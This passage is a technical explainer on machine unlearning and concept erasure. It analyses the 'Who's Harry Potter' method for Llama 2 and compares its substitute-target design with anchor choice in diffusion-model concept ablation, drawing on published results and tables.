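They first describe the formula with both models processing the original text, and they give two reasons why that falls short. After a prompt that names the main characters, the original model is often almost certain of the book's answer already, so further training barely raises the score and the penalty is tiny. The formula can also favour one correct name by penalising another. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "Hermione" at 9, and the reinforced model reverses the two scores. "Hermione" has risen by 1 and drops to 4. "Ron" has fallen, so it keeps its 10 and becomes the label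 by a wide margin. (These numbers are invented too.)

Giving the original model the translated text should reduce both problems. A sentence about Jon doesn't make "Ron" or "Hermione" especially likely to follow, so the original model gives them low scores, and the gap to the reinforced model's scores is large. The paper doesn't explain the combination this way, but the explanation follows from how the algorithm computes the difference.

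### Training on the labels

At each position, the token with the highest final score becomes the generic label. Training then proceeds as usual, with this label in place of the book's next token, so the teacher distribution puts all its probability on one token. The published pseudocode stores the full list of scores for each position, but the written summary of the method states that only the top token serves as the label.

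Training takes about 150 steps at a low learning rate. According to Microsoft's description of the released model, its training took 120 steps and half an hour on four A100 GPUs. That is two GPU-hours, twice the figure in the paper's abstract.

### "Hi, my name is Jon"

Mixing original inputs with labels from a translated text creates a problem with names. Suppose a passage contains this sentence:

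Harry went up to him and said, "Hi, my name is Harry".

In the translated version, Jon introduces himself as Jon. But the training input begins with "Harry", and the label after "my name is" would be "Jon", so the model would learn that a person called Harry introduces himself by another name. Eldan and Russinovich found that models trained this way did produce inconsistent text.

The method adds two corrections. Training ignores an anchor term after its first appearance in a block, so the second "Harry" has no effect on the loss. The method also lowers the scores of generic translations whose anchor terms have already appeared. Otherwise "Jon" could become the label where the book has another word, such as "he", because the translated text is about Jon. The paper doesn't give the size of the reduction in scores.

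Ignoring repeated names is reasonable when the model only has to copy a name from the prompt, since copying requires no knowledge of the books. Ignoring tokens inside a name is less reasonable. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2024) points out that a model that doesn't know an author should give the author's name a low probability, and it can't learn this if training skips the tokens that make up the name.

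Liu and colleagues also tested the method without any correction for this confusion. They erased the French actress Dany Robin, using Donald Trump as the replacement. When they asked the unlearned model for her birth name, it answered that Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump. Their own version of the method changes the replacement name back before training and makes other repairs.

### Forgetting over 120 steps

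Eldan and Russinovich tested the model every 20 steps. The table shows two measures of familiarity with the books, the probabilities of two words after "Harry Potter studies", and three standard benchmarks. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and in WinoGrande, it picks the person or thing an ambiguous sentence refers to.

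| Training steps | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Probability of "magic" | 22.4% | 21.9% | 18.3% | 7.6% | about 0 |
| Probability of "the" | 8.6% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.420 | 0.416 | 0.414 |
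| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.669 | 0.665 | 0.657 |

Most of the measured forgetting happened in the first 20 steps. After step 80, familiarity in completions stopped falling, while benchmark scores continued to drop slightly. The total loss on each of the seven benchmarks was between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points.

The probabilities of the words after "Harry Potter studies" changed at different speeds. The tokens "Div" and "Def" started at 8.0% and 4.9% and dropped to about zero within 20 steps. They are probably the beginnings of "Divination" and "Defence Against the Dark Arts", subjects taught at Hogwarts. "Magic" kept most of its probability for 60 steps. It may have taken longer to remove because it is an ordinary English word that also appears in some of the generic translations.

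"The" ended up with more than half the probability, even though many other continuations would be just as natural. Training on single labels could explain this. If "the" is only slightly more likely than the alternatives in the translated text, it still becomes the label every time, so the model learns to treat it as the only correct answer. Training on the teacher's full distribution would have kept the alternatives.

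Other prompts show clearer replacements. In a sentence about the Defence Against the Dark Arts class, the original model was almost certain to follow "the scar on his" with "forehead". After 120 steps, the first token of "forehead" had a probability of 19%, and "hand" had 62%. The unlearned model continues "Ron and Hermione went" with a trip to the park to play basketball, and it names Sarah and Emily as Harry's best friends. It also makes up biographies for Harry, which Eldan and Russinovich attribute to Llama 2's general tendency to invent answers.

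The benchmarks don't measure neighbouring knowledge, such as facts about the books' publication or the films. The researchers expected the model to lose some of it, because training on the novels could also erase what the model had learned from Wikipedia. In the paper, they call this an unwanted side effect and assume that more training on related material would easily repair it, but they don't report testing this. Microsoft's description of the released model, however, lists knowledge from Wikipedia among the things the method was meant to erase.

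### How the researchers scored familiarity

To measure familiarity in completions, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts, each based on a random passage of 300 words from the books. Some prompts named the main characters and others gave only a hint, such as a three-headed dog. The model completed each prompt, and GPT-4 then looked for knowledge of the series that the prompt hadn't already supplied. It gave one of four grades:

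| Grade | What the completion contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Names or details unique to the books | 1 |
| 2 | Details typical of the genre, such as wizards, that the prompt didn't suggest | 0.2 |
| 1 | Something that could be a lucky guess | 0 |
| 0 | No sign of familiarity | 0 |

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* that the final score is the total number of points divided by the number of completions. A score of 0.290 could mean that 80 of the 300 completions had details unique to the books and 35 had typical fantasy details. A score of 0.007 corresponds to about two completions with unique details, or ten with typical ones.

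The probability-based measure doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement. Eldan and Russinovich adapted 30 of the prompts so that the next token would reveal whether the model was familiar with the books. They sorted the likely tokens by hand into book-specific and generic ones, then added up the probabilities of the book-specific tokens. On average, this total fell from 24.4% to 0.6%. The two measures agree closely, but the prompts for both came from the books used in training, so they provide little evidence about questions in a different form.

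GPT-4's grades were also inaccurate, so although the researchers used them to choose the method's settings, they inspected the final model's completions by hand. Lynch and colleagues rescored the released model with a later version of GPT-4 and the same grading instructions, and got about 0.09. This was 77% below their score for the original Llama 2, but more than ten times the published 0.007. The change of judge and the manual inspection could both have contributed to the difference.

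Lynch and colleagues also argue that the familiarity score especially favors this method. A model scores highly by producing terms specific to Harry Potter, and the training labels teach it to avoid those terms. A model could therefore score near zero and still have knowledge that other tests can detect, as their trivia questions later showed.

### Testing each half of the method

Eldan and Russinovich also tested the reinforced model and the generic translations separately. With the reinforced model alone, no setting they tried lowered familiarity "by more than a factor of 0.3", which presumably means a fall of at most 30%, from 0.290 to about 0.20. Using the reinforced model alone had no effect on simple prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

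The translations alone, with α set to zero, could reduce familiarity as much as the full method did. But even with the least damaging settings the researchers found for reaching this level, benchmark scores were worse than with the full method.

| Benchmark | Original model | Full method, 120 steps | Translations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
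| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

Most of the differences between the last two columns are small, and the paper doesn't repeat the runs to measure chance variation. The exception is WinoGrande, where the loss is about five points in one column and less than one in the other. The translations seem to cause most of the forgetting, and the reinforced model reduces the loss in benchmark scores. This may be because labels from the translated text alone still include words like "magic" in places, so the model needs heavier training to reach the same familiarity score.

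An independent test of the subtraction gave more mixed results. For *MUSE*, an unlearning benchmark, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the Harry Potter books, which it hadn't seen before. To make it forget, they subtracted the reinforced model's influence from the probabilities each time the model generated a token, without using generic translations or retraining the model. They scored from 0 to 100 how closely its output matched the right text, and compared it with a model that had never trained on the material to be forgotten.

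| | Before unlearning | After subtraction | Model without the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting the Harry Potter books | 99.8 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| Answering questions about the books | 59.4 | 55.7 | 28.9 |
| Answering questions about news articles to forget | 63.9 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Answering questions about news articles to keep | 55.2 | 28.3 | 55.0 |

For the books, subtraction stopped most of the word-for-word recitation but left nearly all the knowledge. This fits the weak result Eldan and Russinovich got from the reinforced model alone. For the news articles, subtraction removed more knowledge than it should have and halved the score on articles the model was supposed to keep.

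Lee and colleagues list this procedure as "Who's Harry Potter", although it covers only the half of the method that uses a reinforced model. Liu and colleagues use the same name for the other half, name replacement. They say the original code was unavailable, so they rebuilt this half from the paper's description. Two benchmarks can therefore report scores for "Who's Harry Potter" without sharing any of its main steps. Lynch and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the model that Microsoft released.

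## What the two methods share and where they differ

Concept ablation and the Harry Potter method both aim to make the model respond to the erased concept as the original model responds to a substitute. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for image generators, in which the edited model's noise prediction for the erased concept should match the original model's prediction for another concept. Liu and colleagues describe the text method as imitating a teacher distribution that comes from the same passage with a different name in it. Neither paper compares the two media, so the comparison below is original analysis, and the failures it predicts are inferences from how the two procedures work.

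### One formula for both

Let x be an input that contains the erased concept, and s(x) the same input after the substitution. Write f₀ for the original model's output, f for the output of the model in training, D for the set of training inputs and d for a measure of distance. Both methods minimise

E_{x in D} [ d( f₀(s(x)), f(x) ) ]

where E is the average. In concept ablation, x is a noisy picture with the caption "photo of a Grumpy Cat", and s changes the caption to "photo of a cat". The output is the predicted noise, and d is the distance between two predictions. In the Harry Potter method, x is a passage from the novels up to a certain word, and s puts generic translations in place of the anchor terms. The output is a set of scores for the next token, and d is −log of the probability that the new model gives to the teacher's top token.

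The formula simplifies both methods slightly. Kumari and colleagues use the network being trained, with a stop-gradient, in place of f₀. Eldan and Russinovich use the reinforced model to adjust the scores from f₀ before picking the top token.

Before training starts, f is the same as f₀, so the starting loss is d( f₀(s(x)), f₀(x) ), the distance between the original model's outputs for the substitute and for the erased concept. In an invented example, the original model predicts 0.70 for one pixel under "Grumpy Cat", 0.69 under a near-synonym, 0.50 under "cat" and 0.10 under "car". The squared differences are 0.0001 for the synonym, 0.04 for "cat" and 0.36 for "car". With the synonym there is almost nothing to learn, so the model should still be able to generate the erased concept. With "car" the weights probably have to change much more, which could damage neighbouring concepts. Bui and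 colleagues found both effects when they compared kinds of anchor.

Someone has to choose s, because training does not determine it. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) count this as a weakness of anchors in general and add that a fixed anchor can be unstable or biased.

The two methods make different choices in five places.

| | Concept ablation | Harry Potter method | Predicted failure |
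|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of substitute | A class that includes the erased concept | Usually another individual | Leak with a class, fabrication with an individual |
| Training inputs | Pictures of the substitute | The original books | Leak in images, damage to neighbouring knowledge in text |
| What training copies | The whole prediction | Only the top token | Loss of variety and more confident fabrication in text |
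| Consistency | Both predictions start from the same noisy picture | Many tokens refer to the same person | Statements about the wrong person, or leaked names |
| Truth | A picture makes no claim | A sentence can be false | Fabrication in text |

Some of these failures are already in the teacher distribution, so even a model that imitates its teacher perfectly will reproduce them, and more training can't fix them. Others appear on inputs outside D, which the loss doesn't cover.

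### A class or another individual

Kumari and colleagues say that an anchor concept should be similar to the erased concept or a superset of it. Grumpy Cat is a cat, so the teacher distribution for "cat" may include a few pictures of her. If one in 1,000 "cat" pictures shows Grumpy Cat, a perfectly trained model will still draw her once in every 1,000 attempts when someone asks for her by name. This rate grows with the erased concept's share of the class. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) describes a case where that share was probably large. An existing method called UCE used "impressionism" as the anchor for Monet's style, and its pictures still looked like the original model's. The paper attributes this to the fact that impressionism includes Monet.

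Some generic translations also name a broader class, such as "magic servants" for "house-elves", but the main characters are replaced with other individuals. Jon is a different person from Harry, not a category that includes him, so the name "Jon" shouldn't lead the model back to Harry. Leaks are more likely to come from text the dictionary leaves unchanged, because a passage about Jon can still follow a plot that the original model has learned.

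Substituting another individual for the target should produce more fabrications than substituting a class, because what is true of the other individual may be false of the target. For example, if Jon is the substitute for Harry and the original model completes "Jon was born in" with a particular town, training teaches the model to give that town as Harry's birthplace. Substituting "cat" for Grumpy Cat is less prone to this because whatever is true of all cats is true of Grumpy Cat.

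Several individuals together behave more like a class. Liu and colleagues average the teacher's predictions over 20 replacement names and find that answers such as "I don't know" emerge as the number of names grows. This can happen because specific facts differ from name to name, while "I don't know" is a possible answer for all of them. Suppose that for each name the model gives a probability of 0.80 to a different birth year and 0.10 to words that begin an answer like "I don't know". After averaging, each of the 20 years has a probability of 0.04, while "I don't know" still has 0.10 and is now the most likely answer.

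### Which inputs the training uses

Training directly corrects the model's output only on the inputs in D. In standard concept ablation, those inputs contain the erased name but not the erased appearance. The model should therefore still sometimes produce that appearance when a prompt evokes it without the name, such as by giving the title of a painting.

The Harry Potter method trains on the novels themselves, so nearly every input contains the erased content. The closest counterpart in images is the reverse variant of concept ablation, which trains on pictures of the erased concept. Training on the erased content should leave fewer leaks, because it covers cases where that content has already started to appear, but it may also disturb the large amount of neighbouring material in those inputs. The reverse variant's results fit this fairly well. It removed famous Van Gogh paintings that the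 standard version had left, but it lowered the scores of sibling concepts when used to erase characters.

Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, provide further evidence from autoregressive image generators, which build a picture as a sequence of visual tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence. For one baseline, which resembles the noise-based variant of concept ablation, they inserted the concept to be erased into 1,000 ordinary prompts and trained the model to respond to each with the picture for the unaltered prompt. Their own method trains on the token sequences that the original model generates for the erased concept.

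The table shows results for erasing nudity from a model called Liquid. The leak column gives the share of pictures with detected nudity on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to defeat concept erasure. Lower is better in both columns.

| Liquid | Leak | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.6% | 14.24 |
| Trained on pictures for ordinary prompts | 45.3% | 14.60 |
| Trained on sequences for the erased concept | 3.2% | 15.41 |

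Both columns match the prediction, with fewer leaks and slightly more damage when training uses the erased content. But the training inputs explain only part of the gap. Shakibania and colleagues' method also steers away from the erased concept without a specified substitute, while the baseline steers toward a harmless picture.

In text, the damage should depend on what the dictionary replaces. Liu and colleagues give the example of a page about the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach that also mentions Rantzau, a place in Holstein. If only Wattenbach's name changes, the original model's predictions about Rantzau stay roughly the same, so training mostly repeats what the model would have predicted anyway. Knowledge that depends on the replaced names is more likely to be damaged. For Harry Potter, that could include facts about the films or J.K. Rowling.

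A model can still leak knowledge where the training text has gaps. Eldan and Russinovich suspect this is why their model kept some knowledge of the series, since their text didn't cover the merchandise or the theme park.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write fictitious biographies of the people to forget and trained on those instead of the real Wikipedia pages. This is the text counterpart of training on anchor pictures, because the text contains the erased name but not the true facts. Training on the biographies removed nearly as much knowledge as training on the real pages. This result seems to count against the prediction but doesn't test it, because the prediction concerns prompts that reach the erased content without the name. The test questions gave each person's full name, which was also in the training text.

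### The whole prediction or only the top token

When the original model receives "Jon was born in", it may spread its probability over dozens of towns, with London the most likely at 6%, because it has learned no particular fact about Jon. The Harry Potter method keeps only the top token, so the label is "London" every time this context occurs, and training pushes the probability of "London" after "Harry was born in" toward 100%.

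Training on the whole distribution would leave London with a probability of 6%. The model would still name a town when asked, usually the wrong one, but its answer would vary between attempts. The top-token version should therefore repeat the same fabricated answer more often, so a user who asks twice to check is more likely to be misled.

Single labels should also make the output less varied, as seems to have happened with "the" after "Harry Potter studies". Concept ablation can't choose between a single token and a whole distribution in the same way, because a diffusion model's noise prediction has no top token. Autoregressive image generators can, and Shakibania and colleagues tried both options on Liquid. Training on single tokens erased nudity about as well as training on whole distributions, which did slightly better on three of four benchmarks. But single tokens did much more damage,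 raising FID from 14.24 to 23.24, compared with 15.41 for whole distributions.

The effect may be smaller in language. Shakibania and colleagues point out that many visual tokens are nearly interchangeable, whereas a word often restricts what can follow it. Requiring one particular visual token therefore rules out many others that would have looked just as good. Their method uses no substitute target, so the experiment shows how much of a teacher's output to copy but not which teacher to choose.

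Developers can train a language model on the teacher's full distribution instead of only its top token. Liu and colleagues do this, as do Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, which was inspired by a method for erasing concepts in image generators.

### One person over many tokens

In concept ablation, both predictions start from the same noisy picture and only the caption differs. A language model has no separate caption to change, because the prompt and the unfinished text form a single string. When "Jon" replaces "Harry", the teacher continues a story about someone else, which causes the "my name is Jon" problem.

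Shakibania and colleagues ran into a similar problem with pictures. Their target compares the original model's prediction for the erased concept with its prediction for an empty prompt. When each prediction continued a separately generated picture, the pictures increasingly diverged and the comparison became unreliable. In a test with Coca-Cola as the erased concept, training degraded Liquid's pictures in general well before it removed the brand. Giving both predictions the same partial picture solved this. The Harry Potter method can't use this solution because the partial text contains the name it needs to replace.

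Without a correction, the likely failure is a sudden change of subject, as when Liu and colleagues' model answered a question about Dany Robin with facts about Donald Trump. Both known corrections have drawbacks. Eldan and Russinovich leave an anchor term out of the loss after its first appearance in a block. If "Hermione" appears eight times in a 512-token block, the model learns nothing from seven of those appearances, so names may leak more easily than other details. Liu and colleagues instead move the teacher's probability for the replacement name back to the original name. The teacher then stays on the right subject but still uses the replacement's facts. With a single replacement name, the result is a fluent but false answer about the original person instead of a confused answer about someone else.

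### A picture makes no claim

Someone who asks an altered image generator for Grumpy Cat and gets an ordinary cat may be disappointed, but the picture is not a false statement. It could mislead people if someone published it as a photograph of Grumpy Cat, though the false claim would then be in the caption.

The unlearned Llama model falsely describes Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. Under the formula, this answer counts as a success if the original model would say the same about a person with an ordinary name, because f(x) then matches f₀(s(x)) and the loss is low. Better training should make these fabrications more fluent. They matter little for a fictional wizard, but if a private person had asked a company to delete their data, the model might start giving out false information about them.

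Substitute targets risk teaching false claims to any model that produces statements, whatever its input. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that describe pictures in words. In the first stage of its method, the original model writes a caption for a picture, and a program replaces the words for the erased concept with randomly chosen ones, such as "dog" with "rabbit". The model then trains to give the altered caption for the unchanged picture. This teaches it to say that a dog is a rabbit, whereas the same swap in an image generator would produce a picture of a rabbit when someone asked for a dog.

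### No test covers both media

No study appears to have tested the same choice of substitute in both an image generator and a language model. The closest studies cover both text and images but test other things. *OFMU* (2025) applies one unlearning method to language models and to image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) uses one technique to steer the internal activity of both language models and image generators. One of its image tests measures how well a generator can leave out a pink elephant, but the test doesn't involve choosing a substitute.

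A direct test would need a concept that is well represented in both kinds of model, such as Snoopy. Researchers could erase him from an image generator and a language model, testing "dog", another cartoon dog and something unrelated as substitutes in each. They could then count the leaks and measure the damage to other cartoon characters in both media, and count the false statements in text.

Liquid would be a convenient model for this, because a single network produces both its text and its pictures. Shakibania and colleagues erased up to five kinds of object from the pictures generated by Janus-Pro, which also handles both text and pictures. Its accuracy on general questions about what a picture contains barely changed. They don't report whether it could still describe the erased objects in words.

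## Which anchor works best in image models

To isolate the anchor's effect, Bui and colleagues and *SELECT* each erased the same concept several times with the same method, changing only the anchor. Both found that the best anchor is usually a sibling of the erased concept, such as another breed of spaniel for an English springer. Using a sibling erases the concept fairly well and damages related concepts less than most alternatives do.

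### What erasing one concept does to the others

Bui and colleagues took 25 concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because existing classifiers can recognise them. The concepts form five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has a central concept and four relatives. To find the relatives, they generated 500 pictures of each central concept and checked which other labels often appeared in the classifier's top ten. For English springers, "Clumber spaniel" appeared for 315 of the 500 pictures and "Border collie" for 39.

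They scored each concept by generating 500 pictures of it and counting how often the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses. The damage that erasing concept e does to concept j is the fall in j's score:

Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − G_e(j)

G₀ is the score in the original model and G_e is the score after erasing e. The researchers first erased each concept using an empty prompt as the anchor. They describe the results as a graph in which each concept is a point and each Δ is the strength of the link from one concept to another.

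Strong damage is mostly limited to concepts similar to the erased one. Erasing the English springer reduced its own score to zero and sharply lowered the other dogs' scores, but nearly all the vehicles, instruments and buildings kept theirs. Erasing one concept can also harm a second much more than erasing the second harms the first. Scores for bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) and oboes fell whatever the researchers erased, even Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. The original model was already bad at drawing these two, scoring about 60 to 80% on them and near 100% on most others. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the fragile concepts were bell cotes and projectors, so fragility seems to depend on how well a particular model can draw a concept.

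A top-five score can miss milder damage, because a classifier can still recognise a badly drawn dog as a dog. Bui and colleagues found weak effects on distant concepts when they measured the classifier's confidence instead. The top-five score may therefore make their result look more reassuring than that of Garg and Tiwari, who saw poorly composed dogs after erasing Grumpy Cat.

### Seven anchors for the same concept

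The researchers then erased one concept from each group with seven anchors: a synonym, two siblings, the general class, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

| Anchor | Example | Erased concept | Its relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Waste collection vehicle" for garbage truck | Often remains | Least damage |
| Sibling | Clumber spaniel for English springer | Goes more reliably than with the general class | Little damage |
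| General class | Dog for English springer | Sometimes remains | Noticeable damage |
| Unrelated concept or empty prompt | A concept from another group | Goes | Clear damage |

Synonyms do little damage because they change very little. Among the anchors that do erase the concept, siblings preserved related concepts best in all five groups. Unrelated concepts and the empty prompt did about equally badly.

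Replacing a concept with its general class still damaged related concepts and erased the target less completely. This result is more surprising, since "dog" seems the natural replacement for a breed of dog. Bui and colleagues report scores of 83% when "truck" replaced "garbage truck", 91% when "musical instrument horn" replaced "French horn", and 78% when "audio device" replaced "cassette player". By their definition of the score, most pictures still showed the erased object, although they describe this as a small drop in erasing performance.

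This may be partly because these classes are near-synonyms for the model. When the researchers prompted the original model with "brass horn", the classifier ranked "French horn" among its top five labels for 95% of the images. A model that learns to draw a typical horn may therefore keep drawing French horns. Counting any top-five match also makes erasure look less effective than it is, because the classifier can easily include "garbage truck" among its five most likely labels for a picture of an ordinary truck.

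### Letting training choose the anchor

Choosing a good sibling by hand is slow when there are many concepts to erase. Bui and colleagues' method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for an anchor during training. Write e for the erased concept, a for the anchor, Φ for the original network and Φ̂ for the one in training. Leaving out the noisy picture and the timestep, the objective is

min over Φ̂, max over a: ‖Φ̂(e) − Φ(a)‖² + λ ‖Φ̂(a) − Φ(a)‖²

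Training alternates between adjusting the anchor to increase this sum and adjusting the network to decrease it. Each term affects the two steps differently.

- **The first term, when the network changes,** makes the response to the erased concept more like the original response to the anchor. This is the same erasure step as in concept ablation.
- **The first term, when the anchor changes,** favours an anchor that differs from what the model now draws for the erased concept. This rules out synonyms.
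- **The second term, when the network changes,** keeps the model's response to the anchor as it was.
- **The second term, when the anchor changes,** favours a concept that erasure has already disturbed. Because damage is local, that concept is usually a close relative.

An example with invented numbers shows why the method needs both terms.

| Candidate for "garbage truck" | First term | Second term | Sum with λ = 1 | Sum with λ = 0.2 |
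|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste collection vehicle | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Moving van | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Banana | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

With λ at 1, the value used in the experiments, the moving van has the highest sum. With λ at 0.2, the banana does, because the first term on its own is higher for distant concepts. In the experiments, raising λ improved preservation and weakened erasure.

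The search can produce a mix of several words as the anchor. Gradient descent can't step from one word to another, so the method gives every candidate a weight and adjusts the weights. The weights start out equal, and a setting called the temperature keeps a few candidates dominant so that the anchor doesn't become a mix of every word on the list.

The list of candidates matters a great deal. When training begins, Φ̂ and Φ are identical, so the second term is zero for every candidate and can't yet keep the anchor close. The method therefore considers only the 100 candidates whose text embeddings are nearest to the erased concept's. Bui and colleagues drew candidates from four vocabularies and measured how often the classifier's top five predictions left out the erased concepts and included the ones to keep.

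| Source of candidates | Erased concepts absent | Other concepts present |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 labels | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Tokens from CLIP's vocabulary | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| ChatGPT's list of similar things | 41.8% | 96.5% |

ChatGPT's suggestions were too similar to the concepts being erased. For "church", the search selected chapels, altar rooms and shrines, and the model kept generating churches. The method is automatic, but someone still has to supply a vocabulary without too many near-synonyms.

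With the ImageNet vocabulary, the method preserved other concepts much better than competing methods did. Each of four tests erased five easily recognised classes and checked five others.

| Method | Erased concepts absent | Other concepts present |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| Concept ablation | 96.8% | 66.5% |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 95.7% | 95.6% |

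It scored about one percentage point lower than concept ablation on erasure and 29 points higher on preservation. However, the close anchors left more of the erased concept behind when a prompt used a synonym for it.

The method was less successful at erasing all 25 concepts at once. With the ImageNet vocabulary, the erased concepts were absent from only 65.6% of pictures, while 91.8% of the pictures of other concepts remained recognisable. This is likely because the best anchor for one spaniel is another spaniel, which was also on the list to erase. The second term would then preserve a concept that the first term was meant to remove.

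### Five kinds of anchor on ten concepts

*SELECT* measures the effect of distance. The researchers erased ten concepts, including cats, Pikachu, the Eiffel Tower and knives. For each concept, they tried six sibling anchors and two anchors of each remaining kind. The table gives the averages, with corgis as the example.

| Kind of anchor | Anchors for "corgi" | Suppression | Damage to close relatives | Damage to a wider pool of concepts |
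|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | Welsh corgi, Pembroke corgi | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Visually similar | Dachshund, shiba inu | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Generic or empty | Dog, empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Sibling | Poodle, beagle and four others | 15.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Unrelated | Banana, airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Suppression is the drop in a score that measures how strongly the pictures show the erased concept, and damage is the drop in the same kind of score for other concepts. The score appears to be a CLIP similarity, which stays well above zero even for unrelated pictures, so a small percentage drop can mean a large visible change. In another of the paper's tests, the CLIP score for "cat" fell by only 24% even though a classifier no longer recognised a cat in any of the pictures.

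Sibling anchors suppressed the concept more than generic and empty anchors did, and they did less damage. Unrelated anchors suppressed it most but did about twice as much damage to close relatives as siblings did. Dividing suppression by that damage gives 6.8 for siblings, 5.6 for unrelated anchors, 5.1 for visually similar ones, 5.0 for generic or empty ones, and 3.1 for overlapping ones. Someone who cares much more about removing the concept than about preserving its relatives could still reasonably choose an unrelated anchor.

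These categories are rougher than the table suggests. "Dog" and the empty prompt share a row, although Bui and colleagues treated them as different kinds of anchor, so the row doesn't give a separate result for the general class. The line between a sibling and a visually similar concept is also a matter of judgement. The dachshund counts as visually similar in this test, but the researchers' own method for choosing siblings later picked it as the anchor for corgis.

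### Why some concepts depend more on the anchor

The same paper looks for a cause inside the network. The researchers erased about 300 concepts, divided evenly among objects, celebrities and artists' styles. For each one they took the original model, replaced one of its 16 cross-attention units with the matching unit from the erased model, and measured how much the concept weakened. They repeated this for every unit and worked out each unit's share p(u) of the total effect. The dispersion of a concept is

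D = exp(−Σ p(u) log p(u)) / 16

The value is 1/16 if a single unit has the whole effect, and 1 if all 16 contribute equally. The researchers also tried seven kinds of anchor on every concept and averaged how much of the concept's original score remained.

| | Dispersion | Share of the strongest unit | Score remaining after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 0.23 | 72% | 7% |
| Objects | 0.63 | 26% | 81% |
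| Artists' styles | 0.66 | 24% | 86% |

The paper concludes that concepts with dispersed effects are more sensitive to the choice of anchor. The comparison between categories is weak evidence for this, because the categories seem to use different scores. The reported averages imply an original score of about 0.95 for celebrities and 0.29 for objects. These look like a face detector's accuracy and a CLIP similarity, respectively. A face detector's accuracy can drop to zero when a face changes, but a CLIP similarity can't fall nearly as far.

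Comparisons within a category avoid this problem. The correlation between dispersion and the remaining score is then between 0.37 and 0.41, so dispersion accounts for roughly 15% of the variation. But an average over seven anchors mainly measures how hard a concept is to erase, not how much the result changes from one anchor to another. A concept that is equally hard to erase with every anchor would also get a high average.

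Dogs and corgis provide more direct evidence, with "dog" having the more dispersed effect. After erasure, the classifier still recognised dogs in 3% to 97.5% of pictures, depending on the anchor, compared with 0 to 17.5% for corgis. This is a single pair of concepts, but it makes sense that a broad concept with many appearances would be harder to redirect than a narrow one.

### Siblings without the defining features

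A sibling can still be too similar to the erased concept, so *SELECT* requires siblings that lack the concept's defining attributes. A language model first generates concepts from the same parent class that have a different identity, and the method then filters them in two steps.

After the researchers erased "blood", prompts with words such as "red", "wound" and "stain" could still produce bloodstains. The method's first step therefore uses BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to estimate how strongly each candidate suggests words associated with the erased concept. It keeps the candidates with the weakest associations. The second step replaces the erased name with each remaining candidate in ordinary prompts. A language model rates how natural the sentences are, and the candidate with the most natural sentences becomes the anchor. The runners-up go on a list of concepts whose appearance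 the editing method should preserve.

This procedure chose "dog" for "cat", "excavator" for "garbage truck" and "Batman" for "Spider-Man". The researchers compared its choices with an empty prompt and the word "ground" on nine concepts.

| Anchor | Erased concept recognised | Recognised when the prompt uses a synonym | Close relatives recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
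| "Ground" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% |
| Chosen sibling | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% |

The paper calls "ground" its general anchor, but ground is not the parent class of cats or bananas, so the table doesn't compare siblings with parent classes, the usual default. The sibling runs also had a list of close relatives to preserve, while the others had a list of random concepts, so preservation might depend as much on the list as on the anchor.

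The test on celebrities is cleaner because every run protected the same 100 people. With the editing method SPEED, the detector recognised erased celebrities in 24.2% of pictures when the anchor was "a person" and in 12.7% when it was another celebrity. The recognition rate for protected celebrities hardly changed, at 89.3% and 88.7%. With another method, MACE, switching the anchor from "a person" to another celebrity lowered the rate for erased celebrities from 2.5% to 1.6%, but also lowered the rate for protected ones from 79.0% to 76.9%. The general anchor did slightly better on the paper's combined score.

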